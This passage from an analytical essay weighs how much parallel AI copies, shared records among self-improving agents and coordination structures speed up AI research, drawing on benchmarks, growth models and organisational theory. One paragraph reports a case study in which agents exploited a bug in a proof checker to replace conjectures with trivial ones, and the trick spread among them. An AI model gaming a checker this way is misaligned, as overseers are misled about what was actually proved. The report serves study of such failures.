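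The failures in the pool seem useful. On the paper-review task, with one proposal per round, adding them to a pool of successes raised accuracy from 69% to 73%. On Polyglot, Bhutani and colleagues shuffled the descriptions of failed changes, pairing each with another change's result, and the score fell from 45% to 38%. The size of that drop is surprising, because every shuffled description still described a change that hadn't helped.

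Agents can keep repeating one another even when they have a list of failures. In one Polyglot run, ten consecutive changes, from seven different branches, all made the agent answer several times and take a vote. None raised its score above zero. Bhutani and colleagues reproduce the list of warnings from a later round of that run. It didn't mention voting, because all five entries dated from the first six rounds. The auditor had to point out the repetition and suggest something else.

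It is not yet clear that short records work better than raw histories, because no experiment replaced MetaShare's records with raw histories. The closest comparison is with Group-Evolving Agents, using the same models on the same 60 Polyglot tasks. MetaShare solved 55 at the median of five runs, and Group-Evolving Agents solved 53 in its one reported run. MetaShare tested only about ten agents, compared with 40 for Group-Evolving Agents, and its first agent could solve nothing, while the other system's could already solve 38%. Bhutani and colleagues describe the result only as competitive.

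The records are short, but the system as a whole doesn't always use fewer tokens than DGM-Hyperagents. On paper review it used 52 million tokens and DGM-Hyperagents used 83 million, but on grading mathematics solutions it used 213 million and DGM-Hyperagents used 88 million. Much of the extra token use comes from writing three proposals in each round.

### When isolated agents do better

Sharing lowered the best score in an experiment with video games. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, had agents write programs to play 170 game tasks from the screen alone. Each agent could try its program in the game up to eight times and revise it between attempts. In one version, four agents worked on each task without contact. In the other, four agents paused after four attempts, and each read another agent's code and records and wrote that agent a review. Both groups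 had the same total limit of 32 attempts and about a million tokens of output.

Qiu and colleagues took the best program from each group of four agents. On average, it got 65.2% of the way to the goal when the agents worked alone and 59.8% when they shared experience. A single agent averaged 47.8%, the best of two isolated agents 57.8%, and the best of three 62.4%. By this measure, four agents that shared did about as well as two and a half that worked alone.

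One of the Snake games suggests why. An agent had collected 0, 0, 2 and 1 apples in its first four attempts. It then read another agent's program, which tracked the snake on a grid instead of following individual pixels. It adopted the idea and collected all six apples on its next attempt. This did not raise the group's best score, because the other agent had already collected six. A project can easily copy its best program, so it gains little from teaching a weaker agent to write a similar one. To raise the best score, sharing has to combine ideas that no single agent has all of, or correct an error that every agent would otherwise make. Sharing can also do harm if it draws agents away from approaches that would have worked with more time.

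The apparent benefit of sharing here depends heavily on the comparison. If Qiu and colleagues had compared their sharing group with one agent, sharing would have appeared to add 12 points. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) warns more generally that running the same system several times and keeping the best result raises the score without improving the system's design.

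Two other studies with impressive results also lack a comparison with a group of agents that work separately, so the teams' advantage could come partly from having several lines of search. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a team of nine agents that share a forum, a log of every experiment and lists of dead ends. When training a small language model, the team needed 34 experiments to match the performance that a single agent reached in 65. When both continued from a version that the team had already improved, the team found seven more improvements and the single agent found none in 100 experiments. The team's agents also criticise each other's proposals before running them, which may save experiments even without a shared log. *CORAL* (2026) reports that four agents with a shared memory found solutions that no single agent found, even when given four times the computing.

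The table shows the closest comparisons between agents with and without sharing. For MetaShare, it gives the effect of the records without the auditor.

| Comparison | Without sharing | With sharing | Difference in points | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% | +14.3 | Choice of parents, perhaps the test tasks |
| Weng and colleagues, Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% | +20.0 | Choice of parents |
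| Bhutani and colleagues, paper review | 72% | 78% | +6 | Nothing known |
| Bhutani and colleagues, Polyglot | 28% | 30% | +2 | Nothing known |
| Qiu and colleagues, video games | 65.2% | 59.8% | −5.4 | Reviews used some of the token budget |

The gains look larger as a share of the agents' progress. From the same starting points, Weng and colleagues' agents improved 39% more with sharing on SWE-bench and 66% more on Polyglot. The figure for the MetaShare records on Polyglot is only about 7%. The MetaShare comparison is cleaner, so the larger figures probably overstate the effect of sharing alone. However, Weng and colleagues used stronger models, which may make better use of other agents' findings.

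The kind of work probably matters too. Tools usually combine well, but an agent gains little from having both a program that plays Snake by tracking pixels and one that tracks a grid, because they are alternative solutions to the same problem. AI research contains both kinds of work, so sharing tools and test results should help a project more than sharing half-finished solutions to the same problem. The agents in the game experiment also exchanged ideas only once, with four attempts left to use them, while Weng and colleagues' agents shared in every round.

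### Fixed models, small groups and short runs

The self-improving agents in these experiments could all improve how they used their underlying model, but they couldn't retrain it. So they couldn't discover and share better training methods, the kind of improvement most likely to matter in a race between AI projects. The model mattered more than sharing in the MetaShare runs on Polyglot, where switching to another ready-made model improved performance almost twice as much as the shared records and the auditor combined.

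Improvements to the surrounding program also seem easy for others to use. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent they had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent, also using the newer model. Weng and colleagues' best agents also kept their advantage when run with several GPT and Claude models. A rival that obtained such a program could therefore use it with its own model.

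The groups were tiny compared with a project that runs thousands of copies. Weng and colleagues' agents shared in pairs, and the largest team had nine members. MetaShare's pool would need a different design at a larger scale. If a thousand agents each added a record every round, a pool of 100 would have to discard at least 900 of them. It discards the lowest-scoring records first, so it would lose the warnings about failures before other records.

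These systems also depend on quick, automatic scores. An agent can learn from a coding test within hours whether a change helped, and can then tell the others. In AI research, finding out may take a long training run, and a small gain may be due to chance. Gao and colleagues' team had this problem even with a small language model, so it repeated an experiment with a different random starting point whenever an improvement was small enough to be noise.

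Finally, the runs lasted between 20 and 200 rounds, and most of the tests have a maximum score. An agent that has gone from 20% to 71% can't gain another 51 points, so these scores can't show whether sharing makes improvement permanently faster or only gets agents to the same limit sooner. Weng and colleagues found that the advantage of sharing grew later in the run, and suggest this was because the archive held more ideas to combine by then. But both of their systems switched to a stronger model partway through, so it's hard to tell how much of the late progress came from the accumulated ideas.

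## What many copies working in parallel add

A large AI project could run far more copies at once than any of the sharing experiments did. In his blog debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky warned against assuming that large numbers can replace time. He argued that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do the same work as a hundred working for a hundred years. Both groups put in 10,000 years of labour, but the hundred can build on a century of their own results. He complained that Hanson modelled only human-like workers who were cheaper to make, and left out what happens when minds become faster or better designed.

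Hanson replied that any model that forecasts world trends has to leave out detail. The simplest growth models treat labour as a single quantity, so doubling the number of workers has the same effect as doubling their speed. He added that employers such as Intel weigh a worker's speed, measured in weekly hours, against salary and experience, and that a model in which Intel cared only about speed would leave out a lot. This is a fair defence of simple models, but an employer's choice between a few more hours and a few more staff is weak evidence about whether a hundredfold increase in copies is worth as much as a hundredfold increase in speed.

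### More copies, faster copies and better copies

Suppose a laboratory runs a hundred copies and can afford either a hundred times as many or the same number running a hundred times as fast. If the work is pure thought, each faster copy does a century of work in a year, including the steps that depend on earlier steps. The larger group can do as much only if the work splits into pieces that don't depend on one another. But even a fast copy that plans a training run in a minute still has to wait for the run to finish.

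Better copies may solve problems that no number of weaker ones could. Yudkowsky pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees don't equal one human. He expected AI systems to gain much more from larger and better-designed minds than from speed, and more from speed than from numbers. Hanson answered that his models could include better minds as parts that AIs would buy and sell, and that their disagreement was about how easily anyone could improve those parts.

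A project that already has a good model can get more copies immediately by running it on more chips. Faster copies need different hardware or a more efficient program, and better ones usually need a new round of training. So the number of copies matters most in the short run, when the model and the type of chip are fixed.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, to calculate how much sooner a job finishes when many processors share it. It works equally well for copies of an AI system:

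speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Extra copies speed up only the parts of a job that can be done at the same time. Suppose a job would take one copy 100 days, and 95 days of that work can be divided perfectly among copies. Ten thousand copies would finish that part in about 14 minutes, but the rest would still take five days, so the whole job would be done about 20 times as fast. A million copies would save less than 14 more minutes. Finding a way to divide four of the remaining five days would help far more, because it would raise the maximum speedup from 20 times to 100 times.

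Some work divides well among copies, as a recent software project shows. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic reports that such migrations used to take years and that this one produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks.

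The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran four groups of 16 copies of Claude, each group with its own working version of the code. In about two days, the 64 copies translated 535,496 lines of Zig, about 8,400 lines each. Every change went through two reviews that looked for faults. To keep the copies moving, Sumner barred them from running Rust's build tool or any other slow command, so they couldn't check whether their pieces fitted together. When they finished, nothing compiled, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors.

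The whole port took 11 days. By his account, Sumner spent most of that time reading the copies' output for problems and having Claude change the process when he found one (quoted in Willison 2026). The main translation took two of the 11 days with 64 copies. If the other nine days' work would have taken as long with any number of copies, a single copy would have needed 2 × 64 = 128 days for the translation and 137 days in all, so the 64 copies were about 12 times as fast as one. Ten times as many copies would have cut the translation from two days to about five hours, but the port would still have taken more than nine days. These figures are rough, because copies probably shared some of the other nine days' work as well.

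The port was easy to divide because the old program already specified what each piece of the new one had to do. A test suite with a million checks could show whether the result behaved the same way. AI research often has neither advantage. Suppose a laboratory needs ten two-week training runs, and the result of each determines what the next should test. If one copy takes a week to plan each run, the programme takes 30 weeks. Even if many copies together could plan each run instantly, the programme would still take 20 weeks, which is only 1.5 times as fast.

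The laboratory could save more time by starting runs before it knows whether it will need them. But if each run has three possible results, and each result calls for a different next run, doing all ten stages at once would take 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 19,683 = 29,524 runs, of which the laboratory would use ten. Doing two stages at a time would take four runs instead of two for each pair of stages and would halve the waiting time, if the laboratory has enough chips.

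### Duplicated effort and the parallel exponent

A laboratory can also use extra copies to start more projects, which raises its total output even if no single project finishes sooner. Growth economists describe the relation between the number of researchers and their output with a power:

research output per year = constant × n^λ

The parallel exponent, λ, determines how quickly returns diminish as researchers are added. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, while at λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many to double the output. The table compares two values of λ with Amdahl's law for a job in which 95% of the work can be divided among copies. Figures are multiples of what one copy achieves.

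| Copies | Amdahl's law, 95% parallel | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 17 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 16 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 40 | 631 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 251 | 15,849 |

By this formula, Yudkowsky was right that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred do in a century, as long as λ is below 1. The ten thousand do about 25 times as much in a year as the hundred at λ = 0.7, and about six times as much at λ = 0.4. Still, 25 years of progress in one year would be an enormous gain. If copies that run twice as fast produce twice as much, the formula also implies that doubling their speed raises output as much as having 2.7 times as many copies at λ = 0.7, or 5.7 times as many at λ = 0.4.

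The usual reason for setting λ below 1 is duplicated effort. When two researchers find the same result at about the same time, the second discovery adds little. The economist Charles Jones put this into a model of economic growth in 1995:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if new ideas become harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones.

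Historical growth rates can't determine λ on their own. For technology to improve at a steady rate in this model, the growing number of researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which requires:

λ × growth rate of researchers = (1 − φ) × growth rate of technology

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology improves by 1%. Two explanations fit this record perfectly. In the first, researchers never duplicate one another's work, but ideas become harder to find very quickly (λ = 1, φ = −3). In the second, they duplicate a lot, and ideas become harder to find more slowly (λ = 0.4, φ = −0.6). The two look the same while the number of researchers grows smoothly, but starting thousands of AI copies could make it jump. If it suddenly rose ten-thousandfold, research output would at first rise 10,000-fold in the first case and about 40-fold in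 the second.

Comparisons between firms give more direct evidence. In a 1993 paper, Samuel Kortum reported that estimates of how strongly patents rise with research spending ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6. But patents are a poor measure of ideas, and a firm that doubles its spending may pay higher salaries as well as hire more people. Other growth studies assume a value for λ. In a 2020 paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find, Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues divided the growth rate in each field by the effective number of researchers, which amounts to setting λ at 1.

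That paper estimated that keeping computer chips improving at a steady rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, point out that an AI project could get a similar increase much faster. It might start about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. The human figure already includes any duplicated work among chip researchers, so the comparison is fair if AI copies duplicate one another's work about as much as people do.

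Copies may do better than people for two reasons. First, when a field expands quickly, employers may have to hire less able researchers, so part of the measured fall in output per person may come from lower ability rather than duplicated work. Copies avoid this problem because each new one is as able as the last. Second, researchers at rival firms duplicate work because they keep it secret, while copies in one project can read one another's records.

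However, human researchers differ in training, taste and experience, so they often try different approaches even without talking to one another. Copies of one model may all have the same first idea. Past increases in research effort also took decades, and laboratories, equipment and experiments grew along with the staff. A project that starts ten thousand copies tomorrow may have no more computing power for experiments than it has today. Values such as 0.4 and 0.7 are therefore better treated as assumptions to test than as measurements of what AI copies can do.

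### Copies that have the same ideas

A 2024 experiment gives an idea of how much one model can repeat itself. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of several AI topics. After they used software to compare the ideas' meanings and remove near-duplicates, only about 200 ideas, or 5%, remained per topic. They had given the model the titles of earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them, but the number of distinct ideas still levelled off.

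If 4,000 attempts yield 200 distinct ideas, λ is about 0.64, taking a single idea as the starting point. This estimate is generous because the count had nearly stopped growing by the end, so another 4,000 attempts would have added far fewer ideas than an exponent of 0.64 implies. But the ideas came from short prompts, and copies that had spent a month on different experiments would have more varied material to draw on.

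Using several companies' models may help less than one would expect. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. A similar preference among research copies could leave whole approaches untried.

A project can get more variety from copies with the same weights. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes asking a model for several answers together with their probabilities, instead of asking for one answer many times. In creative writing, the resulting answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. The paper traces much of the sameness to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer familiar text. The method therefore recovers some of the variety the model had before that training. MetaShare's auditor did something similar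 for self-improving agents. A project can also give copies different documents to read, or train some of them as specialists.

More variety doesn't help when the model's most common idea is also the best one, because pushing copies towards less common ideas then wastes their time. Si and colleagues counted distinct ideas, but a laboratory cares more about how many would work.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

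Many copies can also pool their judgement. For example, a laboratory could ask a thousand copies how much an expensive training run would improve its model, and average their answers. If each copy is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, the average will typically be wrong by about 0.3 points.

Copies' errors are unlikely to be independent. If σ² is the variance of one copy's error and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, then:

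variance of the average = σ² × ((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

The first term shrinks as the number of copies grows, but the second doesn't, because averaging can't remove an error that all the copies share. The average is therefore as accurate as one from a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies count as about ten independent ones, and their average forecast is typically wrong by 3.2 points instead of the 0.3 it would be with no correlation. A million copies also count as about ten. Twenty advisers with a correlation of only 0.02 would count as more than 14, so they would beat any number of these copies if each adviser were as accurate as each copy.

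Different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to agree more, and the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. These results make it unlikely that adding a rival's model to the group would bring ρ close to zero, although 60% agreement isn't the same as a correlation of 0.6 and can't be used directly in the formula. Copies of a single model probably have even more errors in common.

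Internal sharing can raise the correlation further. If a thousand copies read the same note before making their forecasts, a mistake in the note affects all of them. A project that wants many separate opinions should collect the forecasts first and let the copies read one another's reasoning afterwards. But if a few copies have seen decisive evidence, their note may improve everyone's forecasts more than the loss of independence harms them. The formula leaves this out because it assumes all the copies are equally accurate.

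### Searching for one success

The formula for averages doesn't apply when a laboratory needs only one correct answer and can recognise it. For example, thousands of copies could each try to write a faster program for an AI chip. The laboratory can time the programs, keep the fastest that gives the right results and discard the others. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

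chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a single copy trying once will almost certainly fail. With a thousand copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and with five thousand it is 99%. Making many attempts in this way is called repeated sampling, and it can turn a model that rarely solves a problem into a system that nearly always does.

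*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested this. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the software-repair test, an open model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Multiplying the attempts by 250 multiplied the solved tasks by 3.5, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.23. This λ understates how useful the extra attempts were, because the score can't exceed 100% and the remaining tasks are the hardest. The video-game agents that Qiu and colleagues kept apart also had diminishing returns.

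Extra attempts bring diminishing returns because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that copies have a 2% chance per attempt on half of a laboratory's problems and no chance on the other half. A thousand attempts at each problem would solve about half of them, and a million would do no better. If every problem had the average chance of 1%, a thousand attempts would solve nearly all of them. Only a better copy, or one that knows something the others don't, can solve the remaining half. Sharing can help here if it gives a copy a missing fact or tool that raises its chance from zero to a small one, because many attempts can then solve the problem.

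The benefit of running many copies also depends on how well their answers can be checked. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, when an answer was chosen by majority vote or by a model trained to rate answers, results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. The right answer was often among the attempts, but these methods failed to select it. If a project's copies produce ten thousand proposals for new kinds of training, the project still has to decide which few to test, and its judgement may be no better than that of ten independent advisers.

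Researchers disagree about how much current models can gain from extra computing on a single task. Genewein and colleagues say that performance soon levels off. An essay by James Tillman for Forethought (2026), a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, argues that some recent models keep improving with far more computing per task than they typically used in training. Tillman counts adding agents to a group as one way to increase computing, which raises the question of whether a model trained in groups of at most 50 agents, for example, would do better still in a group of 5,000. He expects the limits to be higher in fields where partial progress is easy to recognise, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. Both views could be right for different kinds of work, and AI research includes both kinds.

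### Whether sharing widens or narrows the search

Copies waste less effort if they tell one another what they are working on. Suppose there are 100 approaches to a problem, only one of them works, and nobody can tell in advance which. If 100 copies each choose at random, the chance that at least one picks the right approach is 63%. If each copy first posts its choice on a shared list and the others avoid it, they try all 100 approaches and find the one that works.

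The list helps even more when the copies favour the same approaches. Suppose they all choose from the same 20 favourites 80% of the time. Without a list, the chance that at least one copy tries the right approach falls to 37%. With it, the chance is again 100%, because the favourites run out and copies have to take approaches they would otherwise have ignored. This is one way internal sharing could give AI copies a higher λ than human researchers, who often don't know what others in their field are trying. But the copies have to follow the list, and Si and colleagues' model repeated itself even though it had access to its earlier titles.

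Sharing promising results may hold the copies back, because they may abandon their own approaches for the one that looks best so far. In a 2007 paper, *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups of problem-solvers. Each solver either copied a neighbour that was doing better or made small changes to its own solution. Groups that shared information quickly did better at first but settled on a mediocre solution, while groups that shared it slowly kept a wider range of approaches and did better in the end.

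But in a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, human volunteers searched a map for a hidden high-scoring spot, and groups in which information spread quickly did better than the others. The volunteers copied less readily than the simulated solvers, so they kept exploring even when they could see a good result. Whether fast sharing harms a search therefore depends on how readily the searchers copy one another. The evidence on AI agents is mixed. Sharing lowered the best score in Qiu and colleagues' video-game experiments, but in Group-Evolving Agents it brought together tools that separate branches had invented.

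Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which shared information led agents away from the real problem. The agents were trying to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it on problems that were still unsolved. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If the agents had worked alone, the bug would probably have spoiled fewer results, though perhaps nobody would have reported it.

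A project can reduce these risks by having copies share tools, failures and lists of work in progress immediately, but hold back half-finished solutions until several groups have had time to develop their own. The delay slows the work somewhat, so it makes most sense for hard problems where the first good idea is unlikely to be the best.

### Running ever more copies

Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen if individual AI systems stopped improving at about the level of an ordinary person while computing power kept growing. They say that running more copies would not make any one of them more intelligent, but might still create organisations far more capable than any of their members. They estimate that effective computing power, which includes better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. If a project used all of that growth to run more copies,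 its research output would rise about fivefold a year at λ = 0.7 and 2.5-fold at λ = 0.4.

Genewein and colleagues trace the success of human organisations to two advantages. People working in parallel can do more than one person has time for, and people with different specialities can do together what a uniform group can't. AI copies clearly offer the first advantage. The researchers regard it as an open question how far a group of identical models can have the second, even if each copy has different instructions. They say today's AI groups often gain from working in parallel but not from specialising, because a copy told to act as a chemist is still the same generalist.

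Still, they think it would be a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would make little difference to progress. The calculations above mostly support this view. Even at λ = 0.4, a million copies produce about 250 times as much as one. But a million copies produce only about six times as much as ten thousand, while using a hundred times the computing, so a rival with far fewer chips might be less far behind in output than in number of copies.

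By Genewein and colleagues' standard, a superintelligent system has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. If each copy matched one expert in skill and speed, doing ten years of work by 10,000 experts in one year would take about 270,000 copies at λ = 0.7 and about 3.2 million at λ = 0.4. If the copies worked ten times as fast as people, and experiments kept pace with them, 10,000 copies would be enough.

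## What it costs to coordinate many copies

Ten thousand copies would match ten thousand well-coordinated experts only if the copies were well coordinated too. A formula such as n^λ reduces this coordination to a single exponent. A project has to divide the work, get information to the copies that need it, check results, settle conflicts and keep all the copies working towards the same goals. Human organisations put a lot of time and money into all five tasks. Using copies of one model makes some of these tasks much easier but hardly affects others.

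| Part of coordination | Effect of using copies of one model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work | Lowers the cost | Any copy can take any job, but someone still has to find out which pieces depend on one another |
| Routing information | Lowers it a little | Copies exchange messages easily, but each still has to find the few that matter to it |
| Checking results | Leaves it | A second copy may well miss what the first one missed |
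| Settling conflicts | Lowers it | Copies needn't compete for pay or credit, but they can disagree about facts |
| Keeping aims aligned | Nearly removes it at first | Copies start with the same weights, but may drift apart as they learn |

Dividing work among copies can itself be a research problem. Sumner's copies of Claude could use the old version of Bun as a plan, but nobody has a plan like that for inventing a better kind of neural network.

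Shared aims help most in resolving conflicts. Suppose two copies both need the project's last free chips for the weekend. Two people might each exaggerate how promising their experiment was, and their manager would have to allow for it. Two copies with the same aims can give their real estimates and let the better experiment go first. But if one predicts a gain of 3% and the other 2%, and they have seen different evidence, someone still has to work out which estimate is more reliable. Copies with identical weights may also have conflicting instructions, such as when one has been told to finish by Monday and the other to save electricity.

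### Fifty million pairs

If any copy may need to talk to any other, the number of links grows almost with the square of the group:

links = n(n − 1) / 2

If every pair of copies needs a link, ten copies have 45 links, a thousand have 499,500, and ten thousand have nearly 50 million. Suppose each copy has 100 working hours and each link takes six minutes from both copies. A hundred copies then have about 9,000 hours left for useful work, and 500 copies have about 25,000. Beyond that, each new copy takes more time from the others than it adds, until at 1,001 copies coordination takes up all their time.

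A shared message board replaces the separate conversations, but each copy still has to search it. Suppose 10,000 copies each post one message an hour, and ten of those messages matter to a particular copy. A search program that found all ten and wrongly included only 1% of the rest would also return about 100 useless messages. Shared aims don't help, because a copy that is willing to pass on a finding may not know which other copies need it.

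Human organisations reduce the number of links with a hierarchy. If each manager handles ten subordinates, 10,000 working copies need 1,000 managers, who need 100 managers, then ten, then one. This takes 1,111 extra copies and creates 11,110 links, compared with about 50 million if every pair of working copies were linked. But a finding that has to cross from one side of the organisation to the other passes through seven managers. If each takes ten minutes to deal with it, it arrives more than an hour late. If each has a 90% chance of seeing that it is worth passing on, it has a 48% chance of arriving.

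Summaries also lose detail. If there are three layers of managers below the top copy, and each manager condenses ten reports into one of the same length, the top copy reads one word for every thousand that the working copies wrote. An AI project can limit this loss more easily than a human firm because the original reports stay on file and a manager can open any of them, though it still needs a reason to open a particular one.

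### The case for very large AI organisations

Several writers expect AI organisations to escape the limits on human ones. The economist Mancur Olson observed in 1965 that when everyone in a large group will enjoy a benefit whether or not they helped produce it, each member has a reason to leave the work to others. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) argued that designers might avoid this problem by building minds without self-interest, and that identical minds with the same goals could then cooperate perfectly, with no losses from cheating and no need for enforcement. He contrasted this with human organisations, which lose efficiency as they grow and can fall under the control of small interest groups.

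Sotala also expected copies to misunderstand one another less than people do, because people attach slightly different concepts to the same words, while copies' concepts would be very similar. This advantage is limited. If one copy writes that "the second run failed for the usual reason", a copy that hasn't seen the earlier runs would learn little from the message, however similar their concepts are.

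*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a group of brain emulations could keep the same aims. All its members start from one saved state whose loyalties have been tested thoroughly. Each member works for a short period and is then replaced by a fresh copy of that state, so its values have little time to drift. Shulman called such a group a superorganism because its members accept deletion for the sake of the whole. It could solve collective problems without relying on courts. For example, if an improved emulation copied itself without limit, it would soon drive its own wages down to the cost of running it. A superorganism could limit its copying and spend the profits on further research.

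Language models already work somewhat like this. When a copy's context is discarded, it loses any odd habits it picked up during the task, but also most of what it learned.

Hanson raised a similar objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that emulations adapt to the different tasks they work on, and that there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations into one mind. A group that keeps going back to a single saved state would therefore innovate less. He also pointed out that emulations with perfectly matched values can still coordinate very poorly, and he thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains from coordination cheaply. He accepted that copies of one intensively trained emulation would share values more easily and so coordinate a bit better, but he saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger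 scales.

Shulman's paper has a partial answer to the first objection. If a copy needs ten hours to learn the background to a job and returns to its starting state every 40 hours, it spends a quarter of its time relearning. Shulman suggested saving a new state once the copy has learned the background and making further copies from that. This works well for one job, but a project with a hundred different jobs would have to test the loyalty of a hundred saved states and still combine what they had learned.

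Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied the idea to companies and countries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more output. For example, a training run costs the same whether its owner then runs a hundred copies of the model or a million. But the costs of coordinating human employees grow faster than the company does, and eventually they stop it growing. Dai argued that AGI would greatly weaken this limit. He expected countries organised around such systems to out-compete those that refused, unless the countries that refused had some other advantage to compensate.

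Dwarkesh Patel has made some of the strongest claims, in his account of fully automated firms. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes his complaint that people think about how clever a single model will be and overlook what AIs gain collectively from being digital. *AGIs as collectives* supports this with a comparison to human history, arguing that no single human was clever enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees and that it took millions of people building up a culture together.

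According to *the last human ceo*, a summary of Patel's argument, he expects automated firms to spread ideas instantly and to give every bit of knowledge from millions of copies "due consideration". Instant spreading is plausible, but consideration takes work. Suppose that a million copies each learn one thing a day and that considering each lesson takes a minute. About 700 copies working around the clock, less than 0.1% of the firm, could get through them all. But each would see only a small share of the lessons. If two lessons were useful only in combination and went to different copies, neither copy would notice unless they compared notes.

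Neither Sotala nor Shulman estimated how much of a large organisation's difficulty in coordinating comes from self-interest and distrust, and how much from limited attention. Dai's prediction depends heavily on the answer, because copies could almost eliminate the problems caused by self-interest and distrust, but faster reading and better search only reduce those caused by limited attention.

### Dispersed knowledge

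The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for the importance of the second kind in a 1945 essay. He said no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is spread among many people. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half-empty, and is out of date before anyone can report it. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

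*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models mathematically how AI might change this. In one example, each of many local cafés has a manager who knows the neighbourhood, and the model compares total output when headquarters owns the cafés with total output when the managers do. If the managers cannot pass on their knowledge, output is higher when they own the cafés, because headquarters can do nothing with a café without that knowledge. AI changes the result by turning more local knowledge into data that headquarters can use and by letting headquarters handle more data at once.

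For knowledge that headquarters can obtain, central ownership is certain to be better in the model when:

m > (N / K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

There are N cafés in the model, and headquarters can keep track of K of them. Coordination by headquarters makes extra effort m times more valuable, and a is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve alone. With 100 cafés and a = 0.2, if headquarters can follow only 20 cafés, the model guarantees that central ownership is better once m reaches about 6. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, m only has to be just over 1.2. Central ownership may also be better at lower values of m, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

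Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give an early example of centralised decisions from the 1980s, when the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. They expect advanced AI to bring much more centralisation overall, but they also list reasons to keep some decisions local, including rare situations with little data, decisions that can't wait for a distant reply, and laws that require human judgement.

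The model is about giving people a reason to make an effort, so it doesn't carry over directly to copies that need no reward, but its two obstacles still matter. The first is easier for copies to overcome, because everything a language model reads and writes during a job is already data, so a project can keep a full record of it, which no firm can do with an employee's experience. The second is harder, because the copy in charge can't read the whole record and has to decide what to read before it knows what the record contains.

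### Agent teams and single agents on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how coordination affects today's agents by comparing single agents with four kinds of team on six tests. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. In independent teams, the agents worked apart and a program simply joined their outputs. Centralised teams had one agent that handed out tasks and checked the results. Decentralised teams debated until they agreed, and hybrid teams combined central direction with some direct exchange between agents. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total budget. The table gives the average share of each test that they completed successfully.

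| Test | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
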